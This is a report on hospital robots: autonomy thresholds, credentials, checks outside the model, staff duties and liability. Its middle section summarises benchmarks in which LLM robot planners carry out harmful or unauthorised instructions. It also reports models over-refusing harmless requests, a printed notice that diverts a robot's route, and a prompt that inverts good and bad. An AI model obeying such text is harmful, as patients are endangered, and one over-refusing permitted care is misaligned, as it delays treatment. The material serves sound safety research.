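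The threshold for earning more autonomy is weaker than it looks. To move from provisional to earned status, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, along with two conditions on safe fallback and incidents. The figures are for conditional autonomy near people in an institution, such as a robot on a meal round, and do not apply to clinical work. At the 400-hour minimum, the limit allows

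0.25 × 400 / 100 = 1 intervention.

One intervention in 400 hours is weak evidence of a low rate. Suppose interventions happen independently and at a steady rate, and let *λ* be the number expected in 400 hours. The probability of seeing at most one is

*e*^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ*),

which falls to 5% when *λ* is 4.74. A robot with one recorded intervention could therefore have a true rate as high as 4.74 / 4 = 1.19 per 100 hours (at one-sided 95% confidence), nearly five times the limit. Even a perfect record over 400 hours is compatible with a rate of 0.75. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.25, a robot would need about 1,200 hours with no interventions or 1,900 hours with one.

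The test can pass a robot that exceeds the limit or fail one that meets it. A robot whose true rate was one intervention per 100 hours, four times the limit, would still have a 9% chance of passing. One whose true rate was exactly at the limit of 0.25 would have a 26% chance of failing. A supervisor who seldom looks up will also seldom intervene, which lowers the count. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their figures are proposals and have not been validated. For a robot that uses needles, counting punctures would make more sense than counting hours, since a robot can spend most of a shift waiting for patients.

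They also leave open who may issue, suspend and revoke the credentials behind these grants. Hospitals can't use the scheme widely until somebody settles this, because a robot needs a rule for whose signatures to accept.

### When a lawful hospital orders the wrong treatment

Farid Fata, a cancer doctor in Michigan, gave chemotherapy and other infusions to patients who did not need them, including some who did not have cancer. Prosecutors identified 553 victims, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison. His patients had agreed to treatment, but only because he had lied to them about their illness. Fata had a medical licence, his clinics operated openly, and his orders were genuine, so a robot that checked every credential would have given the drugs.

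A robot that required a cancer diagnosis signed by an independent laboratory might also have helped some of the patients, because it would have stopped the infusions for those without one. Patients who had cancer but received far too much chemotherapy would still have needed a clinician to review their cases.

Governments can abuse medicine too. Psychiatric hospitals in the Soviet Union gave antipsychotic drugs to political dissidents with the state's authority. Compulsory treatment may be legal in some cases, but in a system like that one, the licensing body at the top of the chain would have signed every hospital's credential.

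A robot should refuse to give a drug when a specific condition has not been met, such as when the patient says no or the diagnosis is missing, rather than on a general suspicion that the hospital is corrupt. Such suspicions would sometimes be wrong, and patients would go without drugs they needed. Refusal also has a limited effect because staff can give the drug themselves, but a person then has to do it, and that person can object or later give evidence.

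Reporting is harder to get right. In 2010 Angela Swantek, a nurse, visited one of Fata's clinics for a job interview, saw staff giving chemotherapy improperly and complained to the state. The state found no violation, and Fata continued until 2013, when his practice manager reported him to the federal authorities. Good records might have made Swantek's complaint harder to dismiss.

A robot that sent its own accusations to the police would often be wrong and could expose patients' private information. US privacy rules let hospital workers give patient information to an oversight agency if they believe in good faith that the hospital has acted unlawfully, but those rules were not written for robots. A better arrangement is a log of orders, refusals and overrides that inspectors can read and the hospital can't alter. The robot could also send the regulator a monthly count of overrides, without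 patients' names, so that a clinic with an unusual count would stand out. Regulators would have to make the log a condition of using the robot, because a dishonest clinic would otherwise switch the log off.

### Who can switch the robot off

Whoever controls the credentials can also stop treatment from a distance, which is useful if a robot is stolen. In 2022, after Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, somebody locked the machines remotely, and the thieves could not start them.

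Manufacturers may have other reasons to use a lock. In 2023 security researchers reported that trains made by the Polish company Newag contained code that stopped them from running after a stay in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility. The code used the train's location, as a site-specific permission for a medical robot would. A robot maker could use the same method to punish a hospital for missing a payment or hiring an independent repairer. A state could revoke the credentials of clinics that served a region or a group it disliked. An intruder who stole the issuer's key could revoke every hospital's credentials at once.

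Some limits would reduce this danger without protecting thieves. The manufacturer should be able to block unsafe software but not to revoke a hospital's authority, and it should never block software over a commercial dispute. Unless there is an immediate danger, a licensing body should give notice, state its reasons and allow an appeal before a revocation takes effect. A revocation should stop the robot from starting new procedures but let it continue those already under way, so that no patient is cut off from a drug that is keeping them alive.

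The DEA's rule that nobody may bypass a failed check can still apply to the robot, but staff should be exempt because they need to be able to disconnect the robot and run the pump by hand.

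## Do AI models refuse unauthorised instructions, and where should the checks sit?

A robot can have every credential it needs and still act without authority if the software that plans its movements obeys anyone who speaks to it. In many newer robots, this software is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It turns an instruction in ordinary words, along with a description or picture of the room, into a list of actions. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, so a hospital might hope that they would also refuse requests from people with no right to make them.

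### Seventy-two models in a simulated hospital room

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models, each controlling a simulated robot attendant in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received the robot's role, the layout of the room and a list of 11 skills, which included driving to an object, picking it up, changing remote data and switching a machine on or off. It then received one harmful instruction and could either refuse or reply with commands. A dummy server acknowledged the commands, so no physical robot moved. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated at least one of the AMA's principles of medical ethics.

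The 270 instructions cover nine kinds of harm, with 30 for each: delayed emergency responses, discrimination between patients, physical abuse, wrong treatment, privacy breaches, damage to the hospital, obstruction of staff, theft of supplies and unauthorised changes to medical devices. One instruction is to ignore a sounding alarm, and another is to give patient A the drugs labelled for patient B.

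The mean violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Even the safest model committed violations on about 17 of the 270 instructions. The median was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models, which developers keep on their own servers, and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is awkward for hospitals, which often choose software that runs on their own computers because of privacy rules.

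Newer models did better, and larger open-weight models did better than smaller ones. The newest models tested date from April 2026, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so today's best models would probably score better. But results on a real robot could be worse. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when they have to answer in a fixed command format, as robot planners do. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, adds that tests of written answers cover little of what happens once a machine acts.

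Neither medical training nor a short reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly did much to reduce violations. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medically trained models with the general models they came from, and only seven of the medical models had lower violation rates, as would be expected by chance. Among the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, the reminder lowered the mean rate from 90.1% to 84.6%.

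A model could score well on this test by refusing everything, so the researchers also gave each model a harmless version of every instruction. On average, models refused 11.9% of these, an error known as over-refusal. Most refused fewer than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3%. Across all 72 models, over-refusal had no clear relation to the violation rate, but within the Claude and Gemini families, the models that violated least tended to over-refuse most. The reminder also raised over-refusal in MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, from 7.0% to 96.3%.

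GPT models wrote, checked and judged nearly all of this material, so the same weaknesses may affect every stage. The two researchers compared 45 of the judgments with their own and found them broadly consistent. This agreement is enough to trust the large differences between models, but not a gap of two or three points.

### Could the models tell who was speaking?

One of the device instructions was to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a patient's life-support machine. An intensive care doctor could properly give this instruction, but a frightened visitor who doesn't know what the setting does might also give it. The models could not tell them apart because the prompt listed the people in the room without identifying the speaker, and none of the robot's 11 skills let it verify an identity or check an order.

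The benchmark's single violation rate covers both requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as pushing a patient out of bed, and requests that are harmful only when the person asking lacks authority. With so little information about who was asking, a model given the second kind of request should have declined or asked the nurse, and one that went ahead was rightly marked down. But the mark does not show whether that model would have distinguished a doctor from a visitor if it had been given the means to do so.

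This mixture may partly explain why most model families complied more often with instructions to manipulate devices or delay an emergency response than with instructions to steal or destroy things. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the first two kinds of instruction resemble legitimate clinical commands, while the wording makes theft and destruction obvious.

A model can't tell from an instruction's wording whether it is authorised. "Give the patient in bed four her ceftriaxone" is unauthorised if the doctor cancelled the order ten minutes ago, even though it sounds harmless. "Give her no more antibiotics" may be a valid order for a dying patient who has chosen to stop treatment, even though it sounds like neglect. A model with perfect judgment about harmful language could get both wrong, because the facts it needs are in the hospital's records. Adding "I am her doctor" wouldn't help, since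 anyone can say it.

A better test would change the facts while keeping the instruction's wording the same. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) does something similar for household robots, fixing the wording of five tasks, such as turning on a stove, and varying the stated reason from harmless to openly harmful. A hospital version could pair each instruction with two sets of records, one in which the order and consent are valid and one in which they aren't. A model that always obeyed or always refused would score 50%, so a much higher score would require consulting the records and understanding them.

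### Written rules and Asimov's surgeon

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave robot models a list of explicit rules, which they call a "constitution", by placing it before each request. They also built ASIMOV, a set of test questions based on pictures of ordinary rooms and injury reports from US hospitals. In most of the tests, a model judged whether an instruction would break the constitution, and the researchers compared its answers with people's views on whether the instruction was undesirable.

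With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, averaged over two conditions. That constitution has 128 rules, all generated by AI, and runs to about 298,000 characters. The model scored 87.7% under normal conditions and 80.9% when its prompt told it to swap good and bad. With no constitution, the same model scored 83.6% and 33.6%. The written rules therefore added only about four percentage points under normal conditions, but about 47 points when the prompt told the model to swap good and bad.

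The paper's medical example uses the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot that followed this law strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because an incision is an injury. Sermanet and colleagues use a language model to find such cases and amend the rule. The amendment for this case requires the robot to "minimize harm", which allows the surgery.

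The amendment solves the problem the researchers set, but it leaves out whether the patient agreed and whether anyone with authority ordered the operation. Georgette Malette's transfusion probably minimised physical harm, and it was still battery. A robot under the amended law would have had a reason to give her the blood and no reason to look at the card in her purse. (The amendments did not help on the benchmark either. Asimov's three laws averaged 75.1% as written and between 67.7% and 71.9% after amendment.)

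Some of the generated constitutions mention consent. One requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". This rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify who must consent, what counts as evidence or how long the consent lasts. Taken literally, it would also stop the robot from treating anyone unconscious. General rules can be misapplied to trivial tasks too. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

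### What newer tests measure

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. Models were weaker at predicting how an action would change the danger, with a top score of about 74%.

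The part of ASIMOV-2.0 closest to a clinical order gives the model a limit, for instance that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kg, and has it point to the objects in a picture that the robot may handle. The models broke the limit in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. A hospital that typed an order's maximum dose into the prompt would be relying on a similar ability to respect stated limits, though judging an object's weight from a picture is harder than comparing two numbers. The weakness is at least partly fixable, since one robotics model had the lowest violation rate of any tested after training on just 200 further examples.

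Later models have improved. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's actions and passes them to other software that moves it. Hansen and Xu report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that it beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and let it resume once the area was clear.

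The same release included another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions proposed by the software that moves the robot, and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help is useful when a robot can't tell who is speaking. But Eide and Holt point out that the benchmark does not address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. RoboHarm, a September 2026 test cited in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), also concerns unsafe instructions, which are only part of the problem.

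Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical applications, such as healthcare, in its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that the feature that stops work when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Moving the check outside the model

The alternative is to let the model propose actions but give a separate program, a gate, the power to block them. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, explain why a gate that checks only for physical danger is not enough. They imagine a hospital robot authorised to carry a package of medicine to nurse station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that station 101 is closed and packages should go to station 103. The notice may be true or months out of date. The model changes the route, and a safety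 check passes the change because the robot can reach station 103 without hitting anyone, even though nobody with authority has sent the medicine there.

In their design, an authorised person signs a "mission" that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, limits and times. One gate compares every proposed action with the mission, another checks physical safety, and the robot moves only if both accept. Let Π(*s*, *t*) be the set of actions that the mission permits when the robot and its surroundings are in state *s* at time *t*, and let *S*(*s*, *a*) equal 1 if action *a* is safe in that state. The robot may perform *a* only if

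*a* ∈ Π(*s*, *t*) and *S*(*s*, *a*) = 1.

Because permission depends on time and state, the gate can allow a puncture at 09:00 and block the same puncture at 09:40, after the consent record has expired. The gate also tracks where each piece of information came from. The robot can use text seen by its camera to learn about an obstacle, but not to change its destination. If a notice giving a new destination is genuine, a person has to sign a new mission.

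Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 preliminary trials with two models. The models departed from the signed mission in 109 of them, and the gate rejected all 109 departures. The sample was small, and the trials used no physical robot. The gate's design is a better reason for confidence than these results, because a program that compares fields returns the same result for a given proposal whichever model made it, whereas refusal rates can change each time a developer updates a model.

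A second language model would be a less predictable check. Sermanet and colleagues propose an independent "safety brain" that would check instructions before they reach the robot's body, but they have not built the full system. When they tested a second model as a checker on seven dangerous driving commands, it caught between one and all seven, depending on the rules and prompts they gave it.

Some gates combine the two methods. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model once, to translate safety rules into formal logic for the robot's current scene. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against that logic. If the model mistranslates a rule, the software will enforce the mistake. Translation is mostly unnecessary for an infusion, because orders and consent records can already have fixed fields.

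However, a gate can only check information that has a field. If the patient mentions an old reaction to penicillin that is missing from her chart, a language model can identify the risk, while a program that only compares the order with the chart will let the order proceed. The model should therefore be allowed to raise an objection, but never to grant permission or mark a check as passed.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 can call lower-level software as a tool, so a hospital could put the gate at that call, where the request still has a name such as "insert cannula, left forearm". Below that level, the software handles only motor movements, and a program can't easily tell from a joint angle whose arm the needle is approaching. A physical lock on the needle and the pump would give more protection, because even if the planner made a mistake, it could not start the procedure without the gate's approval.

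*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) notes that guardrails of this kind catch explicit hazards but abort the task. On a ward, an aborted task may delay an antibiotic, so the gate needs to alert a nurse to what it has blocked and why.

### One infusion, step by step

Suppose it is Sunday morning and the patient with pneumonia is due 2 g of ceftriaxone at 09:00. A robot with an outside gate could proceed like this:

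1. The model proposes one action in fixed fields: this patient, ceftriaxone 2 g, left forearm, a stated rate, now.
2. The gate scans the wristband and matches it to a patient record.
3. It finds an order for this patient that covers the drug, dose, route and time, verifies the prescriber's signature, and confirms that nobody has cancelled it. It also compares the order with the label on the bag.
4. It verifies the credentials of the hospital, the prescriber and the robot for this ward, using a recent revocation list.
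5. It confirms that the consent record covers this drug, a robot operator and this hour. The robot then asks the patient for her name and date of birth, tells her what it is about to do, and waits for a clear yes.
6. The separate safety program checks the vein, the pump settings and the recorded allergies.
7. If everything passes, the gate signs an approval for this one puncture, valid for perhaps two minutes, and the needle unlocks.
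8. Once the cannula is in, the gate checks again that the order and the consent still stand, and then unlocks the pump.
9. While the drip runs, the gate watches for a cancelled order, new information or the word "stop".

If a check fails or returns no answer before the robot starts, the robot waits, reports the failed check and calls the nurse. In an emergency, a clinician's recorded decision can replace the patient's agreement at step 5.

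The silent checks come first so that the robot doesn't wake the patient for a dose that nobody has ordered. The robot checks again at step 8 because finding a vein can take several minutes, and the doctor may change the prescription in that time.

### How often would the checks be wrong?

Steps 2 to 5 contain four authorisation checks: identity, order, institution and consent. Suppose that each wrongly blocks 2% of valid infusions, and that these errors are independent. The share of valid infusions that at least one check delays is

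1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078, or about 7.8%.

Out of 1,000 valid infusions, about 78 would have to wait for a person. If a nurse needed five minutes to sort out each one, that would take six and a half hours. In practice some errors would coincide, because a network fault can make several checks fail at once. The share of valid infusions held up would therefore lie between 2%, if the errors always coincided, and 8%, if they never did. To bring it down to 2% with independent errors, each check could wrongly block only about 0.5% of valid cases.

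The model's own refusals could easily cost more than the four checks. If it turned down valid infusions at the benchmark's average over-refusal rate of 11.9%, the share delayed would rise to

1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.881 = 0.187, or about 19%.

At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 33.5%, it would be about 39%. These figures only suggest the scale of the problem, because the benchmark's harmless instructions were not for infusions. A hospital could reduce the problem by letting the model stop an infusion only when it can cite a specific reason, such as the patient's remark about penicillin, and not because the request sounds risky.

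An infusion that should not go ahead may be caught by only one of the four checks, because each looks for a different fault. When a doctor has cancelled the order, the patient's identity, her consent and the hospital's credentials are all still in place, so those three checks correctly pass. Only the order check can catch the problem. If each check misses 2% of the faults it is meant to catch, the chance of missing the cancelled order is 2%. Multiplying the four rates would give about one in six million, but that figure would apply if all four checks looked for the same fault.

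A wrong identity is worse, because every later check depends on it. Suppose staff have put Mrs Jones's wristband on Mrs Smith. The gate scans the band and retrieves Mrs Jones's record. Mrs Jones has agreed to ceftriaxone, her doctor has ordered it, and the hospital and the robot are authorised to give it. All four checks pass, and Mrs Smith gets the drug. A rule that requires two identifiers doesn't help if the gate reads both the name and the hospital number from the same band.

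The robot asks for a name at step 5 because only evidence from somewhere other than the wristband can reveal that a patient is wearing the wrong one. If one infusion in 2,000 involved a patient with the wrong band, 100,000 infusions would include 50 such cases. If four in five of these patients could answer, and the question exposed nine in ten of the errors among them, it would catch 36 errors and miss 14. Ten of those 14 would involve patients who could not answer, for whom the hospital needs another check, such as a photograph in the record or a nurse who knows the patient by sight.

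## Which duties stay with hospital staff, and who answers for harm?

Hospitals will still need staff at the bedside, because a gate that blocks unauthorised actions refers doubtful cases to a nurse, and someone has to take over when a robot loses a vein or a blood pressure signal. The law sets some of the staff's duties and professional rules set others, while some stay with staff only because no machine does them well enough yet.

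### Eight duties, and what keeps them with people

Explaining the treatment is mainly a legal duty, which *Montgomery* places on the doctor. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court went further and held that a surgeon could not leave the conversation to a physician assistant. Four years later, the state's legislature let doctors delegate it to certain other practitioners, so this law can change quickly. A machine can already present the risks, but it would be harder to replace the person a patient asks what most people in her position do.

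Staff remain responsible for judging capacity, for both legal and practical reasons. The Mental Capacity Act protects someone who treats a patient without consent if they took reasonable steps to establish whether the patient had capacity, and reasonably believed the patient lacked it. That test does not obviously apply to a machine. Software also can't yet judge whether a patient is weighing the information.

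Choosing the treatment stays with clinicians because of licensing law, which Utah has already relaxed for some drugs.

Confirming identity is the duty most likely to pass to machines. Two people traditionally check that a blood transfusion matches the patient, but for years the Joint Commission has accepted one person with a barcode scanner. Staff will still have to confirm the identity of patients who can't speak.

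The FDA's authorisation of Aletta requires a trained supervisor to watch the robot, and EU law will soon require human oversight of similar machines. These requirements could change, since insulin pumps adjust doses while their users sleep.

Hospital staff need to be able to step in for practical reasons. A robot can stop itself, but if an allergic reaction makes the patient's throat swell, somebody has to treat it. A second robot might give the adrenaline, but a person would still have to be ready in case that robot failed.

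Aftercare also needs staff. Sensors can track pulse and temperature after an infusion, and a camera might spot a swollen arm, but a nurse is more likely to notice that a talkative patient has gone quiet. If the patient has come to serious harm, English law requires a hospital representative to tell them in person.

The institution has a legal duty to report incidents. US hospitals have ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. Software could fill in most of the form from the robot's log, but a person should still decide whether the robot contributed to the death, particularly if the robot's manufacturer also wrote the software.

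### What EU law will require of supervisors

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on supervision. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

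Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reprints the hospital's own duties. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must suspend a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, report serious incidents immediately, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These duties do not yet apply to medical robots. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Robots already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

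MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that the trade body wanted more than a delay and had asked for AI requirements to run through existing device law. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate Commission proposal that would move medical devices to a part of the Act with lighter duties. The July regulation did not make that move, but it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so the manufacturer's oversight duties might be reduced while the hospital's stayed the same.

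An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but has no such direct test of whether a nurse is aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between manufacturers and users, and how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with "effective" oversight. Hospitals could copy a method from airports, where X-ray software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. A robot's console could similarly show a simulated fault, without affecting the patient, so that the hospital learns how often its supervisors notice.

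### Do supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

The most relevant experiment involved noradrenaline, the drug in the earlier example of a robot's order. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline. A screen then showed doses that supposedly came from an AI. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The doctors were asked whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

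Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% if we include cases where they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose. The nurse's scripted attempts to talk them out of their decision worked only 5% of the time.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions made unsafe doses easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors knew that the AI had not been tested on current patients. They also stopped 29% of the safe doses. If 10 of every 1,000 doses from a real robot were unsafe, doctors who stopped doses at the same rates would catch about 8 of them, but would also stop 287 of the 990 safe ones. A hospital would not put up with about 35 needless stops for each useful one, and the doctors would probably learn to stop less often.

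*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

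The two experiments probably had different results largely because the errors were more obvious in one than in the other. Any intensive care doctor would see that a huge dose of noradrenaline is wrong, but a radiologist may not notice that a mammogram has been rated one category too high. Festor and colleagues also asked the doctors to choose a dose before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. A hospital could likewise ask supervisors to choose a plan before they see the robot's, because a supervisor who sees the robot's plan first will tend to look for reasons to accept it.

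*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. It also reports that the AI's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

In all these experiments, someone is given a recommendation and has to make a decision. A robot's supervisor is more likely to make what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an omission error, failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes two ways to hand control to a person. The person can decide when to step in, which requires constantly watching the robot and guessing what it will do next, or the robot can request help when it is uncertain. The second way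 is much less work for the supervisor, but a robot using the wrong body weight isn't uncertain, so it won't request help.

### Taking over, and the alarms that ask for it

A person called to a robot needs time to work out what is going on, and there is little clinical evidence on how long this takes. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. A delay of half a minute could matter a great deal if an artery has been cut, though it would rarely matter for an antibiotic.

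People may also step in at the wrong moment. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of mobile robots outside medicine, novices intervened early, and they often steered the robot into detours. Experts waited until the robot met an obstacle, then guided it away from places where it was likely to fail.

Clinicians often lose track of a situation even without a robot. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 200 incidents from a German reporting system and found such errors in 81.5% of them, though the share among all incidents may differ because staff choose what to report. Most of the errors were failures to notice something or to understand what it meant. A robot that calls for help should therefore show at once what it was doing, what it last changed, which drugs are running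 and why it stopped.

The robot's call is also one of many alarms. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites studies in which emergency nurses faced 150 to 200 alarms a shift, 72% to 99% of them false. At 175 alarms and a 90% false rate, a nurse has to pick out 17 or 18 real ones. Training may not prepare nurses for this. An intensive care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said: "No training has ever told me what the ventilator alarm sounds like."

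### One supervisor with three robots

Aletta's supervisor may oversee up to three machines, so a hospital has to know how often two of them will need help at once. Suppose that each robot needs attention for a share *p* of the time, independently of the others. The probability that two or three need it at the same moment is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 5%, this comes to 0.7%, or about three and a half minutes in an eight-hour shift. If *p* is 20%, it comes to 10.4%, or about 50 minutes. If each robot needs four times as much attention, the overlap is about 14 times as long.

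The odds look worse for the patient than for the supervisor. When one robot needs help, the probability that at least one of the other two also does is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 9.8% at the lower value of *p* and 36% at the higher.

A blood-drawing clinic could easily reach the higher value. In the Dutch trial, about 11.5% of patients did not have blood drawn on the machine's first attempt. Suppose each machine takes a new patient every six minutes, and the supervisor spends one minute loading tubes for each patient and another five on each patient the machine fails. Each machine then takes up

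(1 + 0.115 × 5) / 6 = 26%

of the supervisor's time, and three machines take up 79%. The times are invented, but loading tubes and repeating failed draws would clearly leave little time for watching.

The model also underestimates how much the robots' needs for help overlap. A robot that has to wait for help still needs it, so overlaps last longer than the formula predicts. The robots are not independent either, because a network fault would stop all three at once.

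When a blood-drawing robot stops, the patient is usually safe, so a wait for staff is tolerable. A wait is much less tolerable when a robot is giving noradrenaline. A hospital could let one nurse oversee three antibiotic infusions if the starts are staggered and a named colleague responds when that nurse is busy. For drugs that can cause serious harm within minutes, each robot needs a staff member who isn't responsible for any other robot.

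### Skills that fade without practice

*Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* points out that clinicians who move from operating to supervising still have to be able to do the procedure by hand when they take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that people lose the routine work that keeps them skilled but still have to handle the cases the machine can't.

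Drawing blood shows how this might happen. If a phlebotomist used to do 50 draws a day and the robot now succeeds with 88.5% of those patients, about six are left for the phlebotomist. They have the most difficult veins, so the phlebotomist gets hardly any practice on easy ones.

Studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill after using AI that points out polyps during colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period with AI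 and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. In both studies, the software only marks the screen while the doctor handles the instrument. A nurse whose robot places every cannula gives up much more of the skill. Until somebody studies that directly, hospitals should reserve a share of ordinary cases for people and check supervisors' manual success rates as well as the robot's.

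### Who pays when something goes wrong?

An injured patient usually has to show negligence, which means that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused the injury. Clinicians and supervisors can be negligent, but a robot can't because the law does not treat it as a person.

Hospitals answer for negligent employees under vicarious liability, even if the managers did nothing wrong. Mary Schloendorff lost her case partly because New York protected charitable hospitals. The state's highest court abandoned that protection in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957), a case about a patient burned during surgery. US hospitals can still sometimes avoid liability for doctors who are independent contractors.

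A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a doctor set an 18-year-old's broken leg in a cast that was too tight. His toes turned dark and cold, and the leg was later amputated. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find the hospital negligent for having too few trained nurses to recognise the problem. A hospital that made one person supervise too many robots could face the same argument.

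Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. A product may be defective because of its design, a fault in one unit or inadequate warnings. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a man was injured in the first operation his surgeon had performed with a da Vinci robot without guidance from an experienced colleague. The Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon, because the hospital decides who may use it.

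In the United States, whether a patient has a claim against a device's maker can depend on how the device reached the market. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) bars most state claims against makers of devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but makers of devices cleared as equivalent to older ones generally don't have this protection. Courts have said much less about De Novo devices such as Aletta.

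### One injury with three causes

Suppose a robot is adjusting a patient's noradrenaline, the patient's blood pressure climbs far too high, and the patient has a bleed in the brain. An investigation finds that the doctor entered the patient's weight in pounds, a software fault froze the pressure reading so the robot kept raising the dose, and an alarm sounded for nine minutes while the supervisor was busy with another robot.

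| Cause | Who may be liable | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The doctor, and the hospital as employer | Whether the robot should have compared the weight with the bed scale, which would point to its design |
| Device fault | The manufacturer, and perhaps the software supplier | Whether the hospital had failed to install an update |
| Missed alarm | The supervisor, and the hospital as employer and for its staffing | Whether so many alarms were false that nobody could respond to them all |

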